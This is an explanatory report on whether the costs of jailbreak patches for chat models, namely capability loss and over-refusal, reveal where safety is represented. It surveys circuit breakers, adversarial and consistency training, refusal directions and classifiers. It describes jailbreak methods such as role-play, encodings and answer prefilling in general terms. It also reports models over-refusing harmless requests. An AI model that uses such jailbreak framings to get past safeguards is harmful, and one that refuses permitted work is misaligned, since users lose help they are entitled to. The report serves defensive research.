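# Does the cost of patching jailbreaks show that safety is represented in the wrong place?

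## What are jailbreak patches and safety representations?

Companies that release chat models train them to refuse requests for seriously harmful help. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse, and a patch is a change to the model meant to stop a known jailbreak or a family of them. As a side effect, a patched model may do worse at ordinary work or refuse harmless requests. Some researchers look for the cause in the model's safety representations, the patterns of internal activity that track whether a request is harmful or whether the model is about to refuse. On this view, patches have these side effects because safety training put refusal in the wrong place.

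The idea is appealing because some patches reduce a model's other abilities much more than others do. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The ordinary chat version scored 7.60 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversational skill, and answered 76.7% of harmful requests, averaged over ten test conditions, nine of which were attacks. A version with adversarial training, which trains the model to refuse prompts produced by an attack algorithm, answered only 31.7% but scored 6.00. A third version, patched with representation rerouting (which trains the model's internal activations rather than its answers), answered 9.8% and still scored 7.53. The comparison is imperfect because the adversarially trained model had otherwise received only supervised fine-tuning, so part of its low score may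 be unrelated to the patch.

A patch can also do little harm to a model's capabilities without working on its activations. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b against jailbreaks in two ways, both of which supervise the text of its answers. Off-policy training, which uses a fixed set of refusals, reduced accuracy to single digits on three capability tests. On-policy training, which uses answers the current model itself produces, preserved much more of that accuracy.

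### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. It learns to refuse mostly in a later stage, called post-training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three forms of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model requests paired with good answers and makes those answers more probable. For a harmful request, the good answer is a refusal. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning adds a chain of reasoning about the request before the decision. Preference optimisation gives the model a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Both fine-tuning methods used a mix of 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts.

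*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional target of safety training as a refusal boundary, where the model either complies fully or refuses outright depending on the user's intent. Intent is often unclear from the text. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from a hobbyist, a student or someone building explosives. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to training that rewards the most helpful answer within safety limits.

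A jailbreak keeps the harmful intent of a request but changes the form of the prompt to get past the model's refusal. It might use roleplay, a hypothetical frame, or an encoding, or it might supply the first words of the model's answer.

### Where a patch can act

*SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, separates defences that screen a model's inputs or outputs from defences that change the model's behaviour. Within the second group, it separates adversarial training from direct modification of parameters or representations. Grouping defences slightly differently, by where each fix acts, helps in judging whether safety is represented in the wrong place.

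A developer can patch a jailbreak by training on the model's outputs or on its activations. Han and colleagues use outputs, training the model to respond to a jailbroken prompt as it responds to the bare request, which it already refuses. This training signal specifies the text but not how the network should produce it. Training on activations also changes the weights, but the signal is measured inside the model. For example, representation rerouting pushes activations on harmful text away from their original values, while keeping activations in place on a retain set, a collection of examples that the patch should not affect.

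Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. In its simple form, it acts on every request, harmful or not. *OPIUM* (2026) reports that steering Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, towards refusal cut the share of harmful requests answered from 32.50% to 14.06%, but also cut full compliance with harmless requests from 56.29% to 38.36%.

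The last option is a separate classifier that monitors the conversation and blocks it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first such system cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but it required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The newer system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries and adds about 1% to computation. It starts with a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's activations, and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. A defence can therefore use a model's internal information about harm without editing the model's refusal mechanism.

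Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, recurs in the patches that involve training. It freezes a large weight matrix W, learns two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W (usually with a scaling factor on BA). At rank 32, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs about 262,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The low rank limits the form of the change, but the effect on behaviour can still be large. The patch that sent gpt-oss-20b into single digits was a LoRA patch of rank 32.

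The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log [P(y) / Q(y)]

KL divergence is zero when the distributions P and Q agree. Suppose the original model begins a refusal or an answer with probability 0.5 each, while a patched model begins a refusal with probability 0.9 and an answer with probability 0.1. The divergence of the patched model from the original is then 0.37 (in natural logarithms), and that of the original from the patched model is 0.51, so the order matters. A patch can penalise divergence from the original model on ordinary prompts to limit drift. It can also train the model to match a target distribution by reducing the divergence between them. Han and colleagues have the model in training respond to the jailbroken prompt, have a frozen copy score the same response given the bare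 harmful request, and reduce the gap in log-probability token by token.

### Directions in the residual stream

Most claims about where safety sits concern the residual stream, a name that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use for the vector at each token position that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to. The vector starts as the token's embedding, its initial numerical code. In each layer an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, adds its result, and then an MLP block, which works on one position at a time, adds its own:

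x_mid = x + Attention(x)  
x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have written. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Layers can store separate pieces of information along separate directions in that space, and what one layer writes stays there until another removes it.

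The usual way to find a direction is the difference in means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model, recorded the residual stream at each layer, averaged each set and subtracted:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

In a model whose residual stream had only two dimensions, two harmful prompts might give the activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), with mean (5, 6), and two harmless prompts might give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). The difference between the means is r = (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). We measure how far an activation lies along this direction by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The harmless mean scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8, and the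 harmful mean scores 7.8. A new prompt at (4, 4) scores 5.6, just on the harmful side of the midpoint, 5.3. Steering with r means adding it to an activation, which moves a harmless activation at (2, 2) to the harmful mean, (5, 6).

The subtraction captures whatever differs on average between the two sets of prompts. If refusal training has worked, the harmful prompts are mostly the ones the model refuses, so the result may mix a signal of harm with a signal of refusal, and perhaps with topic or tone. Researchers therefore distinguish a refusal direction, whose strength controls whether the model refuses, from a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model represents content as harmful. Following earlier work, *HARC* (2026) reads the harmfulness direction at the user's instruction and the refusal direction at the formatting tokens between the instruction and the reply.

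### Measuring a patch

Comparing patches requires three measures. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under a given attack. Capability loss is the drop in performance on ordinary tasks after the patch. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, and it must be measured separately because a patched model can be as good at mathematics as before and still refuse to explain how to kill a Python program.

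In an invented example, a model answers 80 of 100 jailbroken requests before a patch, scores 70% on a general-knowledge test, and refuses 5 of 100 harmless questions that contain alarming words. After the patch, it answers only 4 of the jailbroken requests and scores 69% on the test. Those two results make the patch look very successful, but the model now refuses 60 of the harmless questions, which people using it in a hospital or on a security team would quickly notice.

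Patching jailbreaks can make a model refuse more harmless requests. When Nguyen and colleagues applied preference optimisation to Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, attack success on one benchmark fell from 72.1% to 0.0%, but over-refusal rose from 0.4% to 31.6%. Reasoning-augmented training of the same model left attack success at 7.9% and over-refusal at 0.8%. This is arguably the better result, although it would rank second on attack success alone. When Zou and colleagues applied representation rerouting to Llama-3-8B, its MT-Bench score barely changed (8.05 to 8.00), but refusals on a set of ordinary user conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

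In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent four models harmful and harmless requests on matching themes, first in plain text and then encoded. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones in plain text, but 99% of both when they were encoded. The difference between the two rates, which they call the harm gap, fell from 0.82 to zero, yet a benchmark with only harmful prompts would have recorded an improvement.

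How researchers score the replies also matters. Arditi and colleagues use two separate scores. The refusal score looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", while the safety score uses a second model to judge whether the content is harmful. A garbled reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful, so a patch that breaks the model's output may look safe. Overlap between training and test data can also make a patch look better than it is. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports all three quantities for its defence, but its training data included 150 safe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and its over-refusal test used 100 prompts from the same benchmark.

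### Three senses of "misplaced"

Safety could be in the wrong place in at least three senses, and they call for different repairs.

Disconnected safety means that the model represents harm internally, but this signal does not reliably trigger refusal. *HARC* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most clearly in the late layers. One hypothesis is that some jailbreaks work through this gap. If that is right, the model already has the information a patch needs, and the patch only has to reconnect it to refusal.

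Safety is surface-bound when refusal depends on wording, format or the first words of the answer more than on whether the request is harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless cues in the training prompts that the model learns to associate with refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) finds that formulaic openings in the training answers also make a model more sensitive to superficial cues, even when they contain no explicit refusal. Such a model should let through harmful requests in unfamiliar wording and reject innocent questions in alarming wording. Training on more refusals of the same type would then raise over-refusal and might leave capability unchanged.

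A model can have both faults at once. *Mood Matters* (2026) reports that when the grammatical form of a request changes, for example from a command to a conditional, the internal representation of harmful intent stays stable but refusal does not.

Safety is entangled when refusal relies on the same weights or directions as general ability. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) points out that we should expect some sharing, since a model has to work out what a request means before it can refuse it. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) finds no separate linear region of the weights that holds safety, and reports that attempts to filter out safety-relevant components also suppressed general learning.

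Of the three, entanglement most directly predicts a loss of capability, but the prediction does not hold equally well for every model. When Nguyen and colleagues steered a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B towards refusal, its accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 35.5% to 16.5%, and to zero when they doubled the strength. Guessing would score about 25%, so the steered model had probably stopped giving usable answers, which is different from losing its knowledge. Gemma-2-9B, after the same kind of fine-tuning, stayed between 53% and 55% throughout. The two models may not have been disturbed equally, though, because the same nominal steering strength can affect one model far more than another.

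## Can a patch's cost reveal where safety is represented?

The argument that a patch's side effects show where safety is represented has four steps. First, training a model against one family of jailbreaks often makes it worse at ordinary work or makes it refuse more harmless requests. Second, some methods that act on activations stop at least as many jailbreaks with fewer of these side effects. Third, the best explanation of this difference is that these methods act on the part of the computation that deals with harm, while training on outputs also changes other behaviour. Fourth, the original safety training must therefore have put refusal somewhere else, in the wrong place.

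Zou and colleagues come close to this view. They argue that refusal training and adversarial training supervise only the model's output. In their account, this creates refusal states among the model's activations, but an attack that bypasses those states can still reach the harmful ones. They credit the low cost of representation rerouting to "internal control over external supervision".

The first two steps are observations that anyone can check. The third is an inference to the best explanation, so it depends on how well other explanations account for those observations. It also depends on which sense of "misplaced" the argument uses.

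### What each sense of "misplaced" predicts

If safety is disconnected, restoring the link between harm and refusal should take little training, and the patch should hold against attacks that were absent from its training data. A classifier that reads the activations should also detect harm in prompts that get past refusal. *HARC* extends this prediction to the response, hypothesising that the model may still recognise harm as it writes, even after a jailbreak has bypassed refusal at the prompt. It therefore looks for the harm and refusal directions in the response as well.

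If safety is tied to surface features of the text, a patch should increase over-refusal, leave skills such as mathematics intact, and fail again when the wording changes. Llama-3-8B may be an example. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports that the model's guardrails are concentrated in the first few tokens of its output. The method's search for safety-relevant tokens in the model's ordinary answers returned mostly line breaks.

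If safety is entangled with capability, a patch should reduce capability whether it acts on outputs or activations. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* reports that harmful and useful prompts activate overlapping regions.

These predictions conflict, which is a problem for the argument. Entanglement best explains a loss of capability, but if a patch on activations leaves capability intact, that is evidence that the model can separate harm from capability, which counts against entanglement. A defender of the argument could reply that refusal is entangled with capability but the recognition of harm is not. That reply makes a claim about two representations, and the cost of a patch is not direct evidence about either.

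### Other explanations for the cost

A defence can make a model less useful without changing its weights or whatever they represent. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites a result from AgentDojo, a test suite for AI agents, in which false alarms from a separate attack detector cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences that leave the weights unchanged, such as filters, added instructions and rewritten prompts. The most effective, Self-Defend, has the model reflect on a request before answering. It cut the share of unsafe requests that Mistral-7B accepted from 28% to 1%. It also substantially reduced accuracy on specialist questions, and Gemma-2-9B refused more than half of a set of harmless questions containing sensitive words.

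When a patch does change the weights, training on a narrow, fixed set of answers may cause the capability loss. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. At the same score on the new task, supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers erased more of the model's older skills than on-policy reinforcement learning did, and the loss tracked the KL divergence from the original model. None of these tasks involved refusal. If jailbreak patches behave the same way, changing the training method should reduce the capability loss without changing where safety is represented. Han and colleagues and *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) both attribute part of the loss to off-policy training.

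Over-refusal may instead occur because harmful and harmless requests overlap. Sometimes the same wording could be either, as with the question about fireworks, so no representation of the wording can settle what the user intends. A model that must either comply or refuse will then make some mistakes wherever it represents safety. But overlap cannot explain every failure. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which keeps a task fixed while varying the user's intent, found that some models changed their behaviour after a minor paraphrase.

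The overlap may instead lie in the model's activations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (a different team from the one above), trained simple classifiers on the activations of three models to tell 100 malicious prompts from 100 ordinary ones. The classifiers did this well, but they grouped 100 harmless prompts from an over-refusal benchmark with the malicious ones. The team concludes that training against jailbreaks inevitably raises over-refusal. "Inevitably" is too strong, because the classifiers were not trained on alarming but harmless prompts, so nothing in their training distinguished these from malicious ones. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, used linear probes to compare refusals of harmful prompts directly with over-refusals, and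 found that the two become distinct within the early layers.

The models in the published comparisons also differ in more than the patch. For example, the adversarially trained Mistral had different post-training. Zou and colleagues' strongest model, Cygnet, combines rerouting with other methods and scores 8.21 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.05 for the Llama-3-8B model it started from. There is no obvious reason for a jailbreak patch to improve conversation, so the score probably reflects more than the patch. If such differences explain the gap in cost, the gap should shrink when both patches start from the same model and use the same data.

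Finally, a patch may look harmless because nobody measured what it damaged. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts 40 core benchmarks, of which 24 measure only safety and one explicitly measures over-refusal. For circuit breakers, the measured damage depends heavily on the test. On ordinary conversations, Zou and colleagues saw refusals by Mistral-7B rise from 2.0% to 3.4%. On three sets of borderline prompts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw over-refusal by the same base model rise from 13.5% to 37.5%, while attack success fell from 46.1% to 9.3%. They also found that circuit breakers raised over-refusal by less than half a point on Qwen2.5-7B, but probably because the patch had little effect there at all, since attack success fell only from 18.1% to 16.9%.

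### A toy example

A toy example constructed for this report shows how one representation can allow both a patch with a cost and a patch without one. Suppose a model represents each request by two numbers, harm and role-play framing, and computes a refusal score as their weighted sum. A jailbreak at (1, 3) is harmful and relies heavily on role-play. A harmless role-play request is at (0, 3). The developer wants to raise the jailbreak's score by 1.

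Many changes to the weights would do this. The smallest one points in the direction of the jailbreak itself:

Δw = (1, 3) / (1² + 3²) = (0.1, 0.3)

The jailbreak gains 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1, as intended, but the harmless request gains 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. In effect, the patch has taught the model to refuse role-play. Gradient descent on the jailbreak alone would produce the same change, because every step moves the weights in the direction of that one example.

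If the harmless request's score must stay fixed, the role-play weight cannot change, so the jailbreak's whole increase has to come from the harm weight. The weight change becomes (1, 0), which raises the jailbreak's score by 1. It also raises the score of a plainly worded harmful request at (1, 0) by 1, compared with only 0.1 under the smaller change, so this patch should work better against other disguises too.

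Both patches start from the same model with the same two features. The model represents harm separately, though someone who saw only the first patch might conclude otherwise. The difference came from one extra training example, which served the same purpose as a retain set in representation rerouting. A patch's cost alone therefore does not show where safety is represented.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* describes something close to this in a real model. An uncensored version of Llama-3-8B was trained to refuse harmful prompts and answer a set of harmless ones. When the harmless set was about 22,000 general instructions, the model refused 95.75% of grade-school mathematics questions. When the set was 248 prompts made by removing only the harm from the harmful training prompts, the model refused 0.99%. It also answered slightly more harmful requests. The largest rise across three benchmarks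 was from 1.36% to 7.95%.

The two harmless sets differ in size as well as content, but another test suggests content matters. Looser paraphrases, which resembled the harmful prompts less, raised refusals of ordinary chat requests from 21% to 55%, and even looser ones raised them to 60%.

The quality of the representation does matter when the harm signal is weak. If the jailbreak in the toy example moves to (0.1, 3), patching it without affecting the harmless role-play request requires a change of (10, 0). Another harmless request, perhaps about a murder in a novel, has a harm reading of 0.05, so its refusal score rises by 0.5, compared with 0.05 under the earlier fix. Even a well-aimed fix now raises refusal scores noticeably on some harmless requests, because that stray reading is half of the jailbreak's harm signal instead of a twentieth.

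Low cost is therefore much stronger evidence than high cost. If a patch works and really does cost little, the model already had a usable harm signal or could easily learn one. If a patch is costly, there may still be a better-aimed one that nobody has tried.

### The trade-off in image classifiers

The idea that making a model more robust must make it perform worse in other ways is older than chat models. In 2024, Zou and colleagues described the trade-off as "widely accepted as an unavoidable fact". A well-known argument for this trade-off concerns image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing many pixels very slightly.

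*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a classification problem in which robustness provably conflicts with accuracy. Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label with probability p, say 95%. The other d features are mostly noise, each with variance 1 and a mean of η in the direction of the label. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, any one of these weak features is almost useless by itself. But their average has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label more than 99% of the time.

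An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, here 0.06, moves that average from 0.03 to −0.03. The classifier is now wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong feature takes the values +1 and −1, so the same small shift barely affects it. The theorem covers every possible classifier: if ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

accuracy under attack ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p / (1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack. More data would not help, because the tradeoff is part of the problem itself.

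In this argument, even the best possible classifier has to give up features that are informative but easy to manipulate, so a loss of accuracy does not show that a classifier is badly organised. If jailbreaks worked the same way, patching them would reduce performance even if safety were represented in the right place.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, doubt that real images meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes two classes that overlap, because noise can give an example of one class the features of the other. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they found that the closest training images from different classes were 0.21 apart (measured by the largest difference in any pixel value), while a typical attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031. They also proved that if all classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier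 is both perfectly accurate and robust to any change up to r. They call the trade-off "not intrinsic" and attribute it to current training methods. On a set of house-number images, they added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to one robust method. Ordinary accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10%, and accuracy under attack rose from 54.37% to 62.41%.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how training can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs even when a perfect solution exists. Its linear model, like the toy example, makes the smallest change that fits the data. Suppose the true weights on two features are 4 and 0, and the model starts with both at 0. Training on the input (1, 1) with its correct answer, 4, sets both weights to 2. The error in the first weight falls from 4 to 2, but the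 error in the second rises from 0 to 2. If ordinary inputs vary much more along the second feature, the model gets worse overall, even though the new example was correct.

Their remedy is to keep the new model's predictions close to the old model's on a large set of unlabelled inputs. They prove that this removes the loss of ordinary accuracy in linear regression. On CIFAR-10, standard training gave 95.2% ordinary accuracy and adversarial training gave 87.3%. Adding the remedy to adversarial training, with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, raised ordinary accuracy to 91.8% and accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 58.5%.

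The image argument applies only partly to language models. It concerns a single task, telling classes apart, and the nearest equivalent for a language model is telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The argument is therefore relevant to over-refusal, but it doesn't explain why learning to refuse jailbreaks would make a model worse at mathematics. It is also more plausible that harmful and harmless requests overlap than that classes of photographs do, since two people can type the same question with different aims. Yang and colleagues' check has no direct counterpart for jailbreaks, because an image attack stays within a small, measurable distance of the original, while a jailbreak can rewrite the whole prompt.

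Later work has not settled the matter. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still lists the trade-off among the fundamental limitations. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that search and reward models could become more robust without losing effectiveness, although these models only score text. In image research, *Robust Alignment* (2026) traces the trade-off to a mismatch between input features and the network's internal representations. This closely parallels the claim that safety is represented in the wrong place, but it starts from a study of examples near the decision boundary, so it does not rest on the size of the accuracy loss alone.

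### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

A fair test would start from one model, use the same data, compare patches at the same level of robustness and change one factor. Matching robustness is easier than it sounds because most patches have an adjustable strength. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) varied the penalty for drifting on the retain set and the number of attack steps used in training Llama-3-8B. This produced a curve of robustness against compliance with harmless requests, whereas most comparisons give a single point. Such curves make it clear when a patch preserves compliance only because it is weak.

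If changing only the training method, from off-policy to on-policy, removes most of the patch's cost, the argument that safety is represented in the wrong place loses much of its support. *PIPETTE* (2026) made a similar comparison for attacks hidden in the material an AI agent reads. Reinforcement learning reduced ordinary performance less than supervised training did, but still reduced it. If changing only the harmless examples removes the over-refusal, the problem was in the training data.

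Researchers could also keep the data and the retain set fixed and change only whether training acts on outputs or activations. An advantage for activations at equal robustness would be better evidence for the argument than any comparison between unlike models. *Safin-1* (2026) makes a related comparison between a persistent internal "safety state" and a LoRA patch with matched training. The safety state caused much less over-refusal. It also preserved capability better in the 4-billion-parameter model, but neither method was consistently better in the 35-billion-parameter one. This suggests that a separate place for safety can be a good design, but it doesn't show that ordinary models represent refusal in the wrong place.

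None of these comparisons varies the representation. To test its effect, researchers could take several checkpoints of one model and measure, before any patch, how well the activations separate jailbreaks from similar harmless requests. They would then apply the same patch to each checkpoint, with the same retain set, and compare the costs at equal robustness. If the toy example generalizes, cost should rise as the separation weakens. If cost depends only on the training method and the choice of examples, it is a poor guide to where safety is represented.

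## How much do patches cost, and does the training method matter?

Zou and colleagues compared representation rerouting with R2D2, an adversarially trained Mistral model from early 2024. The cost of this patch is very hard to work out, although it looks clearly expensive, because Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, trained R2D2 from the base version of Mistral-7B, which had learned only to predict text.

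### R2D2 and its missing baseline

R2D2 trained against a single automated attack, which searches for text that makes a harmful answer more probable. The researchers kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and trained for 500 steps. At each step, the attack first improved eight of the prompts against the current version of the model. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce the sum of three losses:

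away = −log(1 − p(harmful answer))  
toward = −log p(fixed refusal)  
ordinary = −log p(good answer to an ordinary request)

The first loss makes the harmful answer less likely, and the second makes one fixed refusal more likely. The third uses ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. Without it, a model can satisfy the other two by refusing everything.

R2D2 resists the attack it was trained against. Zou and colleagues found that it answered 7.8% of harmful requests under that attack, compared with 88.7% for Mistral's ordinary chat model. But it answered 59.9% and 68.7% under two attacks in which another language model writes the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues also found it weak against unfamiliar attacks and suggested training on several kinds.

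The cost is less clear. R2D2 scores 6.0 on MT-Bench in both papers, but they report different scores for Mistral-7B-Instruct, the chat model they compare it with. R2D2 is 21% below the 7.60 that Zou and colleagues report for that model and 7.7% below the 6.5 that Mazeika and colleagues report. The text of Zou and colleagues' circuit-breaker paper describes the decline as "over 8%", although its own table implies 21%. The 8% figure may come from the older baseline of 6.5, since the half-point difference is 8.3% of 6.0.

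Neither score is the right baseline, because Mistral-7B-Instruct went through its developer's own post-training, while R2D2 used the training code of Zephyr, a different chat model built on Mistral-7B. Zephyr scores 7.34, but it also had preference optimisation, which R2D2 did not. A proper control would be the same base model, trained with the same code on the same ordinary conversations, without the attack prompts. Mazeika and colleagues report no such model, so the adversarial training might account for most of R2D2's shortfall or very little of it. The same problem affects the other comparison in the circuit-breaker paper, where R2D2 averages 61.2 on the Open LLM tests of knowledge and reasoning and Mistral-7B-Instruct averages 65.4.

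There was also a problem with how researchers tested usefulness. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, point out that earlier evaluations used the chat template (the formatting that marks where the user's message begins and ends) when testing safety but not when testing usefulness, even though deployed chat models use it for every request. The team therefore wrote 40 harmless requests, such as asking for a story, in the same grammatical style as the harmful test prompts. They sent these with the template, counted refusals by hand, and found that R2D2 often refused.

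They conclude that R2D2 had overfitted to its safety objective and to the grammar of the harmful prompts. We would expect this if safety were tied to the surface features of prompts. Some of the points R2D2 lost on MT-Bench could therefore be refusals, because MT-Bench does use the chat template.

### Adversarial training inside the model

R2D2 was slow to train because its attack had to search through combinations of tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues replaced this search with small changes to the token embeddings. Embeddings can vary continuously, so an algorithm can follow the gradient to a damaging change. The method, continuous adversarial training, needed 299 times less computation than R2D2. It also made the five models tested, which had 2 to 7 billion parameters, more resistant to attacks written in ordinary text. The trained models refused far fewer harmless requests than R2D2 did.

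R2D2 is a poor comparison here too, because its training differed in several ways. A change the team made within their own method is more informative. They first tried R2D2's form of the "away" loss, but found no settings that made the model robust and left it even somewhat useful. They then used log p(harmful answer), with a cutoff so that training would not keep lowering it indefinitely. If the harmful answer has probability 0.01, a small proportional change in that probability affects the second loss about 100 times as much as the first. A detail of the loss function can therefore determine whether a patched model is usable.

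Latent adversarial training makes its changes deeper in the network, in the residual stream. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* uses a related idea.

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) describes a method that removes the refusal direction from the model's activations during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without relying on it. Because the direction shifts as training proceeds, the method recomputes it every four steps from 32 sampled instructions. The paper also includes the control that R2D2 lacked, a model trained on the same refusals without the intervention, and measures over-refusal on 100 held-out XSTest prompts.

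These 2024 experiments are weak evidence about what adversarial training would cost a current model, especially one that reasons at length before answering. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* has more recent robustness curves for Llama-3-8B, which at least confirm that the cost depends on the settings.

### Two ways to train on the same prompts

Han and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, starting both of their methods from the same three models and the same prompt pairs. Each pair has a plain harmful request, x, and a jailbroken version, x̃, which wraps the request in role-play or a fictional scenario. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, receives the plain request, while the model in training, the student, receives the jailbroken one.

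In the off-policy method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the teacher answers each plain request once, before training starts. Its answer, ŷ, is normally a refusal. The student then learns to give that answer to the jailbroken request by minimising

L = −Σ log π_student(ŷ_t | x̃, ŷ_<t)

Here π is the probability a model gives to the next token, ŷ_t is the token at position t, and ŷ_<t is everything before it.

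In on-policy consistency training (OPCT), the student writes its own answer, y, to the jailbroken request. The teacher writes nothing. It only scores the student's tokens, as if they were a reply to the plain request. The training signal at each token is the gap

δ_t = log π_student(y_t | x̃, y_<t) − log π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t)

Suppose the first token can only be "Sure" or "Sorry". The student, given the jailbroken request, assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The teacher, given the plain request, assigns 0.01 and 0.99. If the student writes "Sure", the gap is log(0.8/0.01) = 4.38, and training makes that token less likely. If it writes "Sorry", the gap is log(0.2/0.99) = −1.60, and training makes that token more likely. The average gap, weighted by the student's own probabilities, is 0.8 × 4.38 − 0.2 × 1.60 = 3.18. This average is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher,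 which researchers call the reverse KL because the student's distribution comes first.

With unlimited teacher answers, the off-policy loss would measure the divergence in the other direction, KL(teacher‖student), plus a constant. Both methods would then have the same ideal result, a student that treats the jailbroken request exactly as the teacher treats the plain one. But the off-policy students were trained on only one stored answer for each of about 100 prompts, repeated five to nine times. If the stored refusal begins with "I'm" and the student already refuses with "Sorry", the loss still penalises the student, and it reaches zero only when the student reproduces the stored text word for word. The on-policy divergence is zero once the two models agree, so it puts little pressure on a student that already refuses as the teacher would.

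The team tested the patches on harmful requests that were absent from training, using a fixed set of jailbreaks and an adaptive attacker (a language model trained separately against each patched model). They measured capability with GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit).

| Model | Measure | Before patch | Off-policy (BCT) | On-policy (OPCT) |
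|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Adaptive attack success | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 40.9% | 39.4% | 43.4% |
| | MATH-500 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| | IFEval | 84.3% | 45.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Adaptive attack success | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| | MATH-500 | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| | IFEval | 84.1% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Adaptive attack success | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
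| | GPQA-Diamond | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |
| | MATH-500 | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |
| | IFEval | 74.1% | 10.2% | 62.1% |

The two methods did about equally well on the fixed jailbreaks. The unpatched models answered between 32% and 38% of the requests, and no patched model answered more than 4.1%. Against the adaptive attacker, the methods' results differed on the Qwen models. The attacker's exact success rate is uncertain, because the rates in the paper's text for the off-policy Qwen models (about 12% and 4%) are lower than those in its results table. The paper also gives 87% in one place as the share of attacks that off-policy training stopped and in another as the share that succeeded. The detailed results are much closer to 87% of attacks being stopped.

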